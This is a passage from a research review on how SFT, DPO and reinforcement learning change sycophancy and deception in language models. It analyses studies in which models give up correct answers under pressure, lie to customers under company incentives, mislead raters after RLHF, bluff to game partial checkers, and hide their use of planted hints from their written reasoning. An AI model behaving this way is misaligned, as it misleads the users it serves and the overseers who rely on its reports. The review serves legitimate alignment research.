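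Yang and colleagues stress that every SFT checkpoint already had at least 92% of the preference-trained model's score. This ratio understates the contribution of the later stages because the base models did not start from zero. On the opinion benchmark, Tülu 3's base model scored 72.1%, which rose to 84.8% after SFT and 92.0% after DPO. The SFT score is 92% of the DPO score, but DPO accounts for 7.2 of the 19.9 points gained, or more than a third.

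Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards increased sycophancy more than its purpose would suggest. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 8.0 points at SFT, 2.2 at DPO and 11.7 in the final reinforcement learning stage. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, cues had a stronger effect after that stage than before it in 12 of 13 tests on Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. The exception was Tülu 3 70B, where reinforcement learning had changed the weights 45 times less than in the 8B model. On one set of questions, cues raised the probability of the wrong answer by about 7.5 percentage points more after reinforcement learning than before it, in both the 8B Tülu and the 7B OLMo model.

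Tülu 3's rewards for mathematics and instruction following give no credit for agreeing with a mistaken user. Training to follow instructions closely might make a model give more weight to anything the user writes, including a wrong hint. Whatever the reason, an objective can increase sycophancy without rewarding it. However, the evidence comes from one released run per model, and reinforcement learning always followed DPO, so its effect might depend on that earlier stage.

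Preference training could still be responsible for a rise in sycophancy that appears early, at SFT. Yang and colleagues point out that stronger models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote a sizeable part of the SFT answers in these recipes. A student model that imitates those answers could pick up a habit its teacher got from preference training, and comparing the student's checkpoints would then make SFT look like the source.

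## Why preference training can spread sycophancy that imitation does not

Blank and colleagues retrained one checkpoint, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Instruct model after SFT, many times while changing the teachers, the labels or the loss. They did this to separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, because released checkpoints alone are not enough to do so.

The study measured capitulation rather than deference. The model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, the user objects, and the model answers again. The 11 objections range from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." and none of them names another option. The capitulation rate is the share of right answers that the model then replaces with wrong ones. All 49 models answer the 1,000 questions used correctly at first, so a model cannot score worse because it knows less. But the questions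 are easy, since only 7% of MMLU's test questions qualified.

OLMo 3 capitulated 12.5% of the time after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after the final reinforcement learning stage.

### Preference data without visible sycophancy

Almost nothing in the DPO data appears to teach a model to give way to users. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 pairs are conversations with more than one turn. In 11 of these the user corrects a fact, and both answers comply with the correction and differ only in quality. Blank and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how far each answer endorsed a view the user had expressed. Chosen answers did so in 5.9% of pairs and rejected answers in 6.4%. When exactly one of the two endorsed a false view, it was the chosen answer only 10.6% of the time. Someone reading the pairs would probably expect training on them to reduce sycophancy.

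The source of the answers mattered more than their visible content. The rate was 21.1% after training on only the pairs that GPT-4.1 judged, which mix answers from 23 models. It rose to 38.1% after training on only the pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one.

To find out what students learn from the Qwen answers, the team kept the same prompts and trained 15 more students on answers from other pairs of teachers. They predicted each student's capitulation rate from $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates of the chosen and the rejected teacher. This log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation between students ($R^2 = 0.76$). The table gives the rates for eight of the pairs, in per cent. Every student had a rate of 12.5% before this training.

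| Chosen teacher | Rejected teacher | Chosen teacher's rate | Rejected teacher's rate | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 13.6 | 0.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 32B | 0.6 | 13.6 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | 44.9 | 24.2 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2 | 44.9 | 5.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | 46.4 | 27.1 | 17.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | 27.1 | 46.4 | 11.9 |
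| Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 4B | 5.3 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 6.6 |

The first two rows use the same answers, but swapping the labels lowers the student's result from 38.1% (35% in the paper's text) to 0.6%. The student trained on swapped labels also had lower overall accuracy on MMLU (39.3% against 57.7%), partly because it wrote long answers that the length limit cut off.

The chosen teacher's capitulation rate poorly predicts the student's. Llama 3.1 8B capitulates more than three times as often as Qwen3 32B, yet its student ended up far less sycophantic. The student of the original Qwen pair capitulates almost three times as often as the more sycophantic of its two teachers.

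The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears because it depends heavily on one very small model, Qwen3 0.6B. That model almost never capitulates to a bare objection, so the six pairs that include it have by far the most extreme log-ratios. Among the other ten, $R^2$ is only about 0.2. The sign of the log-ratio correctly predicts whether capitulation rises or falls for 14 of the 16 pairs, but so does a simpler rule, that it rises when the larger model is the chosen one and falls when the larger model is the rejected one. The two rules make different predictions only when the larger teacher is the less sycophantic, as in the last four rows of the table. In those rows, the log-ratio rule is right for the OLMo 2 students and the size rule is right for the Qwen students. The difference between the teachers clearly determines how the student changes, but that difference may not be sycophancy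 itself.

### The same objective with other answers

Tülu 3 gives the clearest evidence that DPO does not raise capitulation by itself. On the same test, the official 8B model's capitulation rate fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO and 5.3% after reinforcement learning. Blank and colleagues then reran DPO from the SFT checkpoint with Tülu's DPO prompts, but took the chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. The rate rose to 27.0%, and to 28.6% when they used OLMo 3's full preference dataset instead.

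The effect of this training also depends on the kind of objection. When the user names a wrong option ("No, the answer is B"), OLMo 3 already gives way 97.5% of the time after SFT, so the rate can barely rise. Tülu 3 gives way 71.4% of the time after SFT, and the rate fell to about 60% in both retrained versions, even though the same training more than doubled how often the model gave way to a bare objection.

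Other tests of OLMo 3 confirm that the effect is narrow. Yang and colleagues used escalating arguments and citations, and capitulation rose only from 60.5% to 63.8% at the DPO stage. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) planted the model's first verdict on a moral question and found that the Instruct training as a whole lowered capitulation.

### Imitation and seven contrastive losses

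Blank and colleagues next kept OLMo 3's preference data and changed the objective. They tried SFT on the chosen answers alone and six other losses that use both chosen and rejected answers, including SimPO, which needs no reference model, and two versions of anchored preference optimisation (APO). The last column of the table gives the share of replies to an objection in which the researchers could not identify an answer.

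| Training after the SFT checkpoint | Capitulation (%) | Unreadable replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 1.8 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| DPO | 31.6 | 6.1 |
| APO-Zero | 32.4 | 10.7 |
| KTO | 33.6 | 13.9 |
| SimPO | 39.2 | 7.4 |
| IPO | 42.4 | 27.2 |
| ORPO | 44.1 | 0.1 |
| APO-Down | 44.5 | 48.9 |

Imitation produced a rise of 8.8 points, 46% of the rise under DPO. All six alternatives to DPO produced a rise at least as large as DPO's, although the figures for IPO and especially APO-Down are unreliable because so many replies were unreadable.

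ORPO is the most informative comparison because it only adds a contrast term to the SFT loss, here with a weight of 0.1. The rate was 44.1% with ORPO and 21.3% with SFT. The learning rates differed slightly (8 × 10⁻⁶ for ORPO and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for SFT), but that seems unlikely to have doubled the rate. ORPO was also one of the objectives that best preserved a model's persona in the six-way comparison by Vennemeyer and colleagues, which used pairs from other sources. An objective can evidently preserve one trait on one dataset and greatly change another trait on a different dataset.

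The gap between SFT and DPO is harder to interpret. SFT's learning rate was five times DPO's, which might be expected to favour SFT, but DPO saw twice as much text, and nobody matched the two by distance from the starting model. Imitation also does harm here, though its effect is hard to attribute to any one teacher because many different models wrote the chosen answers.

### How a contrast overshoots its examples

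A simplified model shows why the two kinds of loss behave so differently. Suppose the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of its features $\phi(y)$, such as its length or how readily it accepts a correction, minus a normalising constant. The average SFT update to the weights then points in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{chosen}}[\phi] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\phi]$$

and the average DPO update, ignoring how strongly the loss weights each pair, points in the direction

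$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{chosen}}[\phi] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}[\phi]$$

The SFT update depends on the difference between the teacher's answers and the student's, so it vanishes once the student's answers have the same features as the teacher's. In DPO, the difference is between the chosen teacher's answer and the rejected teacher's. The student's current behaviour doesn't affect this difference, because the normalising constant is the same for both answers and cancels. The update shrinks as the margin between the answers grows, but nothing makes it stop when the student reaches the chosen teacher's level.

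Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by counting bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two instead raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on both sides left it almost unchanged, at 6.1. In the simplified model, the SFT update on headings is 3 − 5.9 = −2.9 and the DPO update is 3 − 2 = +1.

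Overshooting is useful for improving capabilities, which was Geng and colleagues' goal. They trained Tülu 3's 8B SFT checkpoint with DPO to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Neither teacher was much better than the student, yet the student's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above what the official preference data achieved. OLMo 3's Qwen pairs were built the same way, and one of the differences between the paired models that this training transfers seems to be how readily they give in when a user objects without giving a reason.

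The training pairs contain almost no objections, so the contrast must act on some feature of ordinary answers that also affects how a model responds when a user objects. Nobody has identified that feature, so this explanation is incomplete. One possibility is attention to the user's latest message. Qwen3 0.6B keeps its answer after 99.4% of bare objections but gives way 59.1% of the time when the user names a wrong option, so its stability under bare objections looks more like a failure to react than a firmly held answer. The student with swapped labels shows the same pattern, giving way after 0.6% of bare objections and 81.7% of the time when the user names a wrong option. If this is right, DPO made OLMo 3 more responsive to users in general, and so more likely to capitulate.

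A second experiment also compares imitation and contrast on text with no visible trace of the trait. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen2.5 7B write sequences of numbers. A second copy of the model, prompted to love a particular animal, scored five sequences for each request. The highest-scoring sequence became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. The researchers then trained students with SFT or DPO, once with the original labels and once with the labels reversed, and asked each student for its favourite animal.

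The normal and reversed students' preferences differed by 13.3 for cats and 13.2 for lions with DPO, compared with 1.2 and 2.3 with SFT. DPO had no clear advantage for pandas, where both methods gave about 1.4. DPO also trained on up to 30,000 examples and SFT on up to 10,000, which may explain some of the gap. SFT's effect was small but fairly consistent. The normal student favoured the lion more than the reversed student did on 96% of the questions, so imitation passed on some of the trait here too.

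### Why filtering the data fails

If a few thousand bad pairs caused the rise, a developer could delete them. Blank and colleagues tried two ways of finding such pairs. The first averages the difference in internal activations between the SFT and DPO models' replies to the test questions. It then scores each training pair by how closely the activation difference between its two answers matches the direction of that average. In an earlier study, removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. Removing as many as 60,000 made no real difference to capitulation.

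The second method, logit-linear selection, scores a pair by how much a system prompt describing the behaviour raises a model's probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The team trained some students on the 25,000 highest-scoring Qwen pairs and others on 25,000 random ones. The two groups did not differ under OLMo 3's own training settings, and across 24 students trained with more aggressive settings, the selected pairs added less than three points. While looking for a suitable system prompt, the team found that telling the SFT model that it yields to social pressure raised capitulation by 16 points, while telling it that it is extremely sycophantic and always agrees with the user raised it by less than one.

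The method does work on Tülu 2.5, an older collection of preference pairs, where selected subsets made students more sycophantic than random ones did. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports the same for several student models. Some preference datasets therefore do contain pairs that contribute unusually strongly to sycophancy. In the Qwen data, however, the same two authors wrote every pair, so each pair reflects a little of the same difference between them.

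Results from random subsets of the Qwen data are consistent with this. The rate was 14.3% after training on 10,000 pairs, 27.3% after 50,000 and 33.0% after 100,000. Deleting pairs at random lowers the rate only by reducing how much the model trains, so it also loses the other benefits of that training.

A diffuse difference between chosen and rejected answers is also easy to miss when measuring a dataset's sycophancy. Yang and colleagues scored training data by how strongly the text activated a direction linked to sycophancy inside each model. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets, and they take this as evidence that SFT is the main source of exposure to sycophancy. But a dataset's average score measures the overall level of sycophancy in its text. A preference dataset with an unremarkable score can still have a large effect if its chosen and rejected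 answers differ consistently.

### When the preferences themselves are biased

In the OLMo 3 data, nobody preferred agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the more familiar case, in which the people who compare answers favour those that agree with the user. They assume unlimited comparison data, a reward model flexible enough to fit it, and an optimiser that reaches the exact maximum of the RLHF objective. Each reply to a user with a false belief either agrees ($A = 1$) or does not ($A = 0$). From the formula for the optimum given in the first section, they derive the change in the probability of agreeing:

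$$P_{\pi^*}(A=1) - P_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(A=1) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(A,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty (the paper uses $\beta$ for the inverse of this weight). Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average $e^{r/\beta}$ than other replies under the starting model.

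If every agreeing reply scores $\Delta$ more than every correcting one, a starting probability $p$ becomes

$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{\Delta/\beta}}{p\, e^{\Delta/\beta} + (1 - p)}$$

Suppose the model agrees with the user's mistake 20% of the time, the reward model gives agreement an advantage of 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.25. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{2}$, or about 7.39, which raises its probability to 1.478/(1.478 + 0.8), or about 65%. With $\beta$ at 1, the probability would rise only to 29%. With $\beta$ at 0.25, a model that started at 1% would reach about 7%, so confident knowledge gives some protection. If the advantage were −0.5 instead, training would reduce the original 20% to about 3%.

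When rewards vary within the groups of agreeing and correcting replies, the strength of the KL penalty can determine whether sycophancy rises or falls. Suppose agreeing replies always score 1, while 90% of correcting replies score 0 and the other 10% score 5. Agreement has the higher average reward, so a strong penalty ($\beta = 10$) gives a small rise in sycophancy. With a weaker penalty ($\beta = 1$), training favors the few corrections that score 5 strongly enough that sycophancy falls.

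The bias in the reward comes from comparisons between replies that agree with the user and replies that correct them. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the average reward gap between the agreeing and correcting replies equals the average log-odds that people prefer the agreeing one. This average can be negative even when people choose the agreeing reply most of the time. For example, if they choose it 60% of the time in 90% of the pairs and 1% of the time in the rest, they choose it 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are −0.09. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may share the mistaken belief.

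Researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement. For each question with a user's opinion or objection attached, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with three public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers used different system prompts for the two kinds of reply, so some of the gap may reflect tone. Choosing the best-scoring of several answers made a model more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less so on the others, as the theory predicts. Because the reward favoured correction on most prompts, RLHF need not increase sycophancy overall, although a PPO-trained checkpoint in the same study was more sycophantic than its SFT predecessor.

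Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false view. The smallest penalty that prevents a rise is

$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta} \mid A=1]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta} \mid A=0]}\right)$$

In the example, the penalty is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which cancels the advantage and returns the probability to 20%. The resulting model is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF model among all models that agree no more often than the starting model. The penalty keeps sycophancy at its starting level rather than lowering it, so any sycophancy learned during SFT remains. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false views during training, and a model under strong optimisation may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues proved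 the result but did not train a model with the penalty.

The penalty would probably not have prevented the rise in sycophancy in OLMo 3. In its preference data, an answer that endorses a false view beats one that does not only 10.6% of the time (log-odds of about −2.1). Under this theory, training on such comparisons should reduce sycophancy. But the theory treats each prompt separately, and the data contain almost no prompts in which a user objects to an answer. The model's behaviour on such prompts depends on how the network generalises from other prompts, which an analysis of the ideal optimum does not cover.

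### What belongs to the objective and what to the data

The training data determine whether preference training makes a model more or less sycophantic. DPO's loss does not itself favour sycophancy, and with the right pairs it makes a model less sycophantic. The objective determines what the model learns from those pairs. Imitation moves it toward the chosen answers, while a contrastive loss pushes it along the difference between chosen and rejected answers and can carry it past both. The large rise in OLMo 3's sycophancy required both a contrastive loss and a consistent gap between the teachers. Blank and colleagues therefore suggest choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, or letting a judge pick from a large pool of models.

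The share of the rise that each factor explains is less certain. The published intervals cover variation between test questions but not between training runs, and every student had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The comparison also leaves out RLHF. Fitting a reward model to the Qwen pairs and then training OLMo 3 against it would show whether the effect depends on applying a loss directly to fixed pairs or would arise from any method that learns from the same preferences.

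## Deception under imitation, preference training, reinforcement learning and self-play

A model that drops a right answer when a user objects may now treat the new answer as correct, or it may assert the new answer while still representing it as false. Tests of sycophancy rarely distinguish these cases. Studies of deception try to, but they define deception differently, so a training method can look harmful in one study and harmless in another without the results conflicting.

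### Error, lying, indifference and concealment

A false statement is an error if the model has the fact wrong, but a lie if a tester can show that the model has it right. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) measures lying in this sense with KnownLieBench, a benchmark that first checks whether the model can state the truth. Indifference to truth falls between error and lying. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called it bullshit, meaning speech intended to affect the listener without regard to whether it is true. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures it by how loosely a model's claims follow its beliefs.

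A speaker can also mislead people without saying anything false, by leaving something out. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured how far a conversation moved the listener's beliefs from the truth. Lies, omissions and honest mistakes all affect this measure. When the listener also grades the model's work, training may reward the model for misleading them.

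Finally, a model can conceal why it gave an answer, even a correct one. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) planted answers in prompts and checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned using them.

### Lying to a customer under an incentive

KnownLieBench has the model play a customer-service agent in one of eight fields, such as airline refunds or debt collection. Each of its 112 cases has a written rule, a customer record and a request, and in 64 of them the customer is entitled to what they ask for. Before the conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the rule gives this customer. The lying rate is calculated only over the entitled cases where it answers correctly. The model then gets a private note explaining why the company would rather not pay, and talks to a customer played by GPT-4o mini.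 GPT-5.1 judges the conversation and must quote any claim it marks as false.

With a customer of medium trust, the lying rate ranged from zero for GPT-5.5 to 48% for Llama 3.1 8B and 52% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without the incentive, the rate was at most 2.1% in the 16 models with a published control figure, so ignorance of the rule cannot explain most of the false claims.

However, the knowledge check covers only the entitlement. If the agent invents a fee or a deadline, that also counts as a lie, although nobody tested whether the model knew the claim was false. Counting only lies from conversations in which the agent never mentioned the remedy owed lowers the average rate from 21.9% to 14.7%. The private note also puts strong pressure on the agent to lie. In the refund cases, it tells the agent to avoid a cash refund "by any means available to you in the conversation", which is close to an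 instruction to lie. A model that recognises the scenario as a test may also behave better in it than with real customers.

The same researchers used the benchmark to train Llama 3.1 8B to favor either the company's interest or the customer's. In SFT, the model imitated its own highest-scoring conversations. DPO and GRPO used the same kind of reward, with GRPO sampling new conversations during training. One reward depended on the final outcome, such as whether the customer got the refund, and the other on whether the judge had found a lie. The table shows the change in the lying rate on new cases, in percentage points with 95% intervals. Before this training, the model lied in 51% of conversations in the tests of the outcome reward and 47% in the tests of the lie-based reward.

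| Method | Reward | Trained toward the company | Trained toward the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Outcome | +1 (−8 to +9) | −11 (−18 to −3) |
| DPO | Outcome | 0 (−8 to +8) | −5 (−14 to +2) |
| SFT | Judged lies | +5 (−4 to +13) | −2 (−11 to +6) |
| DPO | Judged lies | +8 (−1 to +15) | −1 (−10 to +7) |
| GRPO, 50 steps | Outcome | +2 (−6 to +10) | −2 (−10 to +6) |

Of the ten changes, only the 11-point fall after SFT toward the customer's interest is clear. It does not show that SFT reduces lying more than DPO does, because their intervals overlap from −14 to −3. The intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because they come from resampling conversations and each setting had only two training runs.

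Deception clearly fell only when training rewarded the outcome; rewarding the absence of lies, which is closer to training for honesty, had no measurable effect. An agent that grants the refund has nothing to lie about, so SFT may have changed whose side the agent takes without changing its readiness to lie for the company. Measuring how often the trained model lies when it still withholds the remedy would help show whether that readiness changed.

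The GRPO results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because GRPO ran for 50 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, while SFT ran for hundreds of updates at a rate 100 times higher. Training toward the company had few examples to reinforce, because only 10% of the original model's conversations ended the way the company wanted. The researchers did not tune the settings and warn against reading these results as proof that a behaviour cannot change. In a smaller test on Qwen3.5-27B, SFT and DPO moved the lying rate by 2 to 4 points in the expected directions, but the intervals extended at least 16 points on either side.

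Training had a clearer effect on how often lies succeeded. After SFT with the lie-based reward, the share of lies that succeeded in conversations without an incentive rose from 41% to 77% when training favoured the company, and to 76% when it favoured the customer. Few lies occur in such conversations, so the intervals for both increases are wide (about +11 to +62 points). Because the increase was nearly the same whichever side the training favoured, the researchers attribute it to training on these conversations rather than to the training's goal.

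### RLHF and claims the rater cannot check

The worry that RLHF teaches models to mislead the people who grade them predates these benchmarks. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that RLHF made models better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right without making the answers right more often. This finding concerns evaluators' mistakes and does not by itself establish that the models knew their answers were wrong.

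Liang and colleagues tested a shopping assistant that is given a table of product features, while the user sees only prices and asks for a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. They varied whether the table listed the feature as present, listed it as absent or left it out, then compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. After RLHF, the share of replies claiming that the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the table left it out, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the table listed it as absent. Llama 2 7B changed by similar amounts.

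To find out whether the models had become confused about the products, Liang and colleagues also asked them directly, in a multiple-choice format, and took the probability of the answer as the model's belief. Their Bullshit Index compares the belief $p$ with the explicit claim $y$, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false":

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, the correlation is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it claims that the first and last are true, the correlation is zero and the index is 1. A model that always asserted the opposite of its belief would also score 0.01, because a consistent liar's claims depend on the truth as closely as an honest speaker's do.

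The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF (interval 0.216 to 0.355), and Liang and colleagues conclude that the models still tracked the facts but had stopped reporting them reliably. The index partly depends on the first result, though. Once a model answers "yes" to nearly everything, its claims vary little, and any correlation with them tends to be small for that reason alone. The claims also kept some connection with the facts, since after RLHF Llama 3 claimed the feature less often when the table listed it as absent (67.9%) than as present (97.8%).

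False claims that an absent feature was present look more like lying than indifference to the truth, since the assistant had the correct information in its prompt. Claims about features the table didn't cover fit Frankfurt's description of indifference better, because the assistant had no information either way and said whatever would please the user.

This experiment shows what RLHF can do with a particular kind of feedback. A user who sees only the price cannot tell a true claim from a false one, so a reward based on immediate satisfaction favours the more attractive claim. DPO on the same ratings would receive the same signal, as would SFT on the best-rated replies. The experiment lacked those controls, so the rise could come entirely from the feedback rather than from RLHF itself. The effect was also much weaker outside the shopping test. Paltering, the use of true statements to mislead,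 rose by 57.8% in that test, 7.9% across 100 other assistant roles and 4.1% on political questions.

### Base models as a baseline for RLHF

Abdulhai and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned ones in conversations between two models. The speaker knows the true facts $\phi$, such as a house's features, and the listener starts with beliefs $b_0$. After $n$ statements by the speaker, the beliefs are $b_n$, and the measure of deception is

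$$R = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\Big)$$

or the average amount by which each statement moved the listener away from the truth. In a test with 20 human annotators, it correlated with human ratings of deception at 0.79, better than the four other measures tried. But a true statement and a false one can cancel. If the listener begins with a belief of 0.5 on every feature, learns one fact correctly and accepts one lie, the total distance from the truth does not change.

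The table gives the scores for Llama 3.1 when the prompt contained no request for deception. The researchers rescaled the measure to run from 0 to 1.

| Task | 8B base | 8B instruct | 70B base | 70B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading a buyer to view a house | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Giving nutrition advice | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Asking for a charity donation | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
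| Dividing items in a negotiation | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The instruct models misled the listener less in the nutrition and charity tasks but more in the housing task, where the score rose by 32% in the 8B model and 235% in the 70B model. Abdulhai and colleagues write that instruct models often became more deceptive in the negotiation as well, but the Llama scores there fell or stayed the same. If the rescaling is linear, a score of 0.5 means the conversation left the listener no better or worse informed, so a percentage rise from 0.20 depends on an arbitrary zero point. Even so, the rise in the 70B model is the largest change in the table.

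Abdulhai and colleagues attribute these differences to RLHF, though elsewhere they describe the same instruct models as products of supervised fine-tuning. As in the sycophancy studies, comparing base and instruct models cannot isolate the effect of one objective. Meta trained the Llama 3.1 instruct models with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, on data that changed between rounds, and may not have used reinforcement learning.

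The base model is also a questionable baseline for deception. The prompt tells the seller to get the buyer to view the house, but a base model may not pursue that goal at all, as Abdulhai and colleagues suggest. If so, better instruction following would make the model a more effective and more misleading seller without changing its disposition toward honesty. In the nutrition task, accurate advice serves the goal, so the same improvement could lower the deception score.

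A second experiment in the same paper gives more evidence about objectives because it keeps the task and starting model fixed. Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the housing task. The model's deception score was 0.37 after SFT and 0.25 after SFT on a filtered set of conversations. KTO gave 0.44 when the reward was task success and 0.28 when it was a low deception score. With that same low-deception reward, REINFORCE (a simple reinforcement learning algorithm) reached 0.20 and PPO 0.11. Changing KTO's reward lowered the score by 0.16, about as much as switching from KTO to PPO with the reward held fixed.

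PPO's advantage may be partly an artefact, because the same measure, based on a language model's estimates of the listener's beliefs, served as both its reward and its test. The PPO-trained seller could have learned to write replies that score well with this estimator. Its task reward was also lower than that of filtered SFT (0.40 against 0.52). Human ratings of the final conversations, or a listener from another model family, would better test whether the trained seller was more honest.

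### When a checker rewards bluffing

In RLVR, the model has no human rater to please, but the program that scores its answers may be able to check only some of them. For example, a test can confirm that code has a bug by finding an input that breaks it, but no set of tests can confirm that code is correct. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies rewards with this weakness. On a buggy program, the model can bluff by answering "correct", which always earns a reward of $b$, or it can answer "buggy" and give a counterexample, which earns $r$ if the checker accepts it. If the checker accepts a share $p$ of the counterexamples, an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average.

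In a GRPO group of $n$ answers of which $k$ are bluffs, the expected advantages over the group's average reward are

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}(pr - b)$$

Suppose $b$ is 0.7, $r$ is 1 and $p$ is 0.6, and two of eight answers are bluffs. The average reward is 0.625. A bluff scores 0.075 above that and an honest attempt scores 0.025 below it, so training makes bluffing more likely. If the model gets better at finding counterexamples and $p$ rises to 0.8, both signs flip and training makes honest attempts more likely.

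The simple prediction is that honesty survives when $pr/b$ is above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov tested it on small models with logic puzzles, code and school mathematics, and every run above 1 ended with the honest answer on more than 20% of the relevant items. Slightly below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model improved before it stopped making honest attempts. To test this, they used a control reward, the lottery, which rewarded honest attempts at random at the starting model's success rate. Its expected reward matched the checker's at first but did not rise as the model improved. On one set of logic puzzles with $pr/b$ at 0.95, all four models trained with the checker became less honest and then recovered, ending at 68 to 85% honest, while all of the lottery models ended up bluffing.

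The objective, the prompts and the initial expected reward were the same in both groups, so none of these determined whether the model ended up honest. An earlier stage of training could also change the result. On harder puzzles, models trained from the start with $pr/b$ at 0.92 fell to 4–15% honest before ending at 20–47%. A model first rewarded only for valid proofs stayed at least 67% honest at the same ratio in all three runs.

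The other items in the training set matter as well, because "correct" is the right answer for programs without bugs. Learning to say it there also makes the model say it about buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov add this effect to the condition, which becomes

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate on items where the model still gives both verdicts, and $\kappa$ is the relative pull from items where the unchecked verdict is right. The pull weakens as the model starts giving the same verdict every time on those items, which is why some runs first become less honest and later recover. Too large a reward for finding bugs causes the opposite problem. With $pr/b$ at 3, two code models ended up calling only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. They scored 93% and 87% on buggy programs, so both would have looked highly honest on a test that included only buggy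 programs.

To check whether the collapsed models were lying or had lost the ability to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart, Bottman and Oblomkov used a probe fitted before reinforcement learning. It still separated them well in ten collapsed models, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the models still represent the truth and are bluffing. However, at its original cutoff, the probe's classification matched the model's false answer on 55 to 98% of the misreported puzzles. The models had kept the information needed to tell the puzzles apart, which rules out simple ignorance, but it is less clear that they still represented their own answers as false.

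### Hidden reasons and hidden effort

Dhoot and colleagues tracked concealment across the public checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think model. They used 100 multiple-choice questions that every checkpoint could answer correctly at least half the time, and before each one they placed a hint, a wrong answer in a block of metadata. A model follows the hint if it switches to the planted answer, and conceals it if it does not acknowledge relying on it in its written reasoning. The last column of the table is the product of the other two, and is approximate because the researchers corrected the concealment rates for chance.

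| Checkpoint | Follows the hint (%) | Conceals it when following (%) | Follows and conceals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19 | 43 | 8 |
| DPO | 15 | 57 | 9 |
| RLVR | 10 | 51 | 5 |

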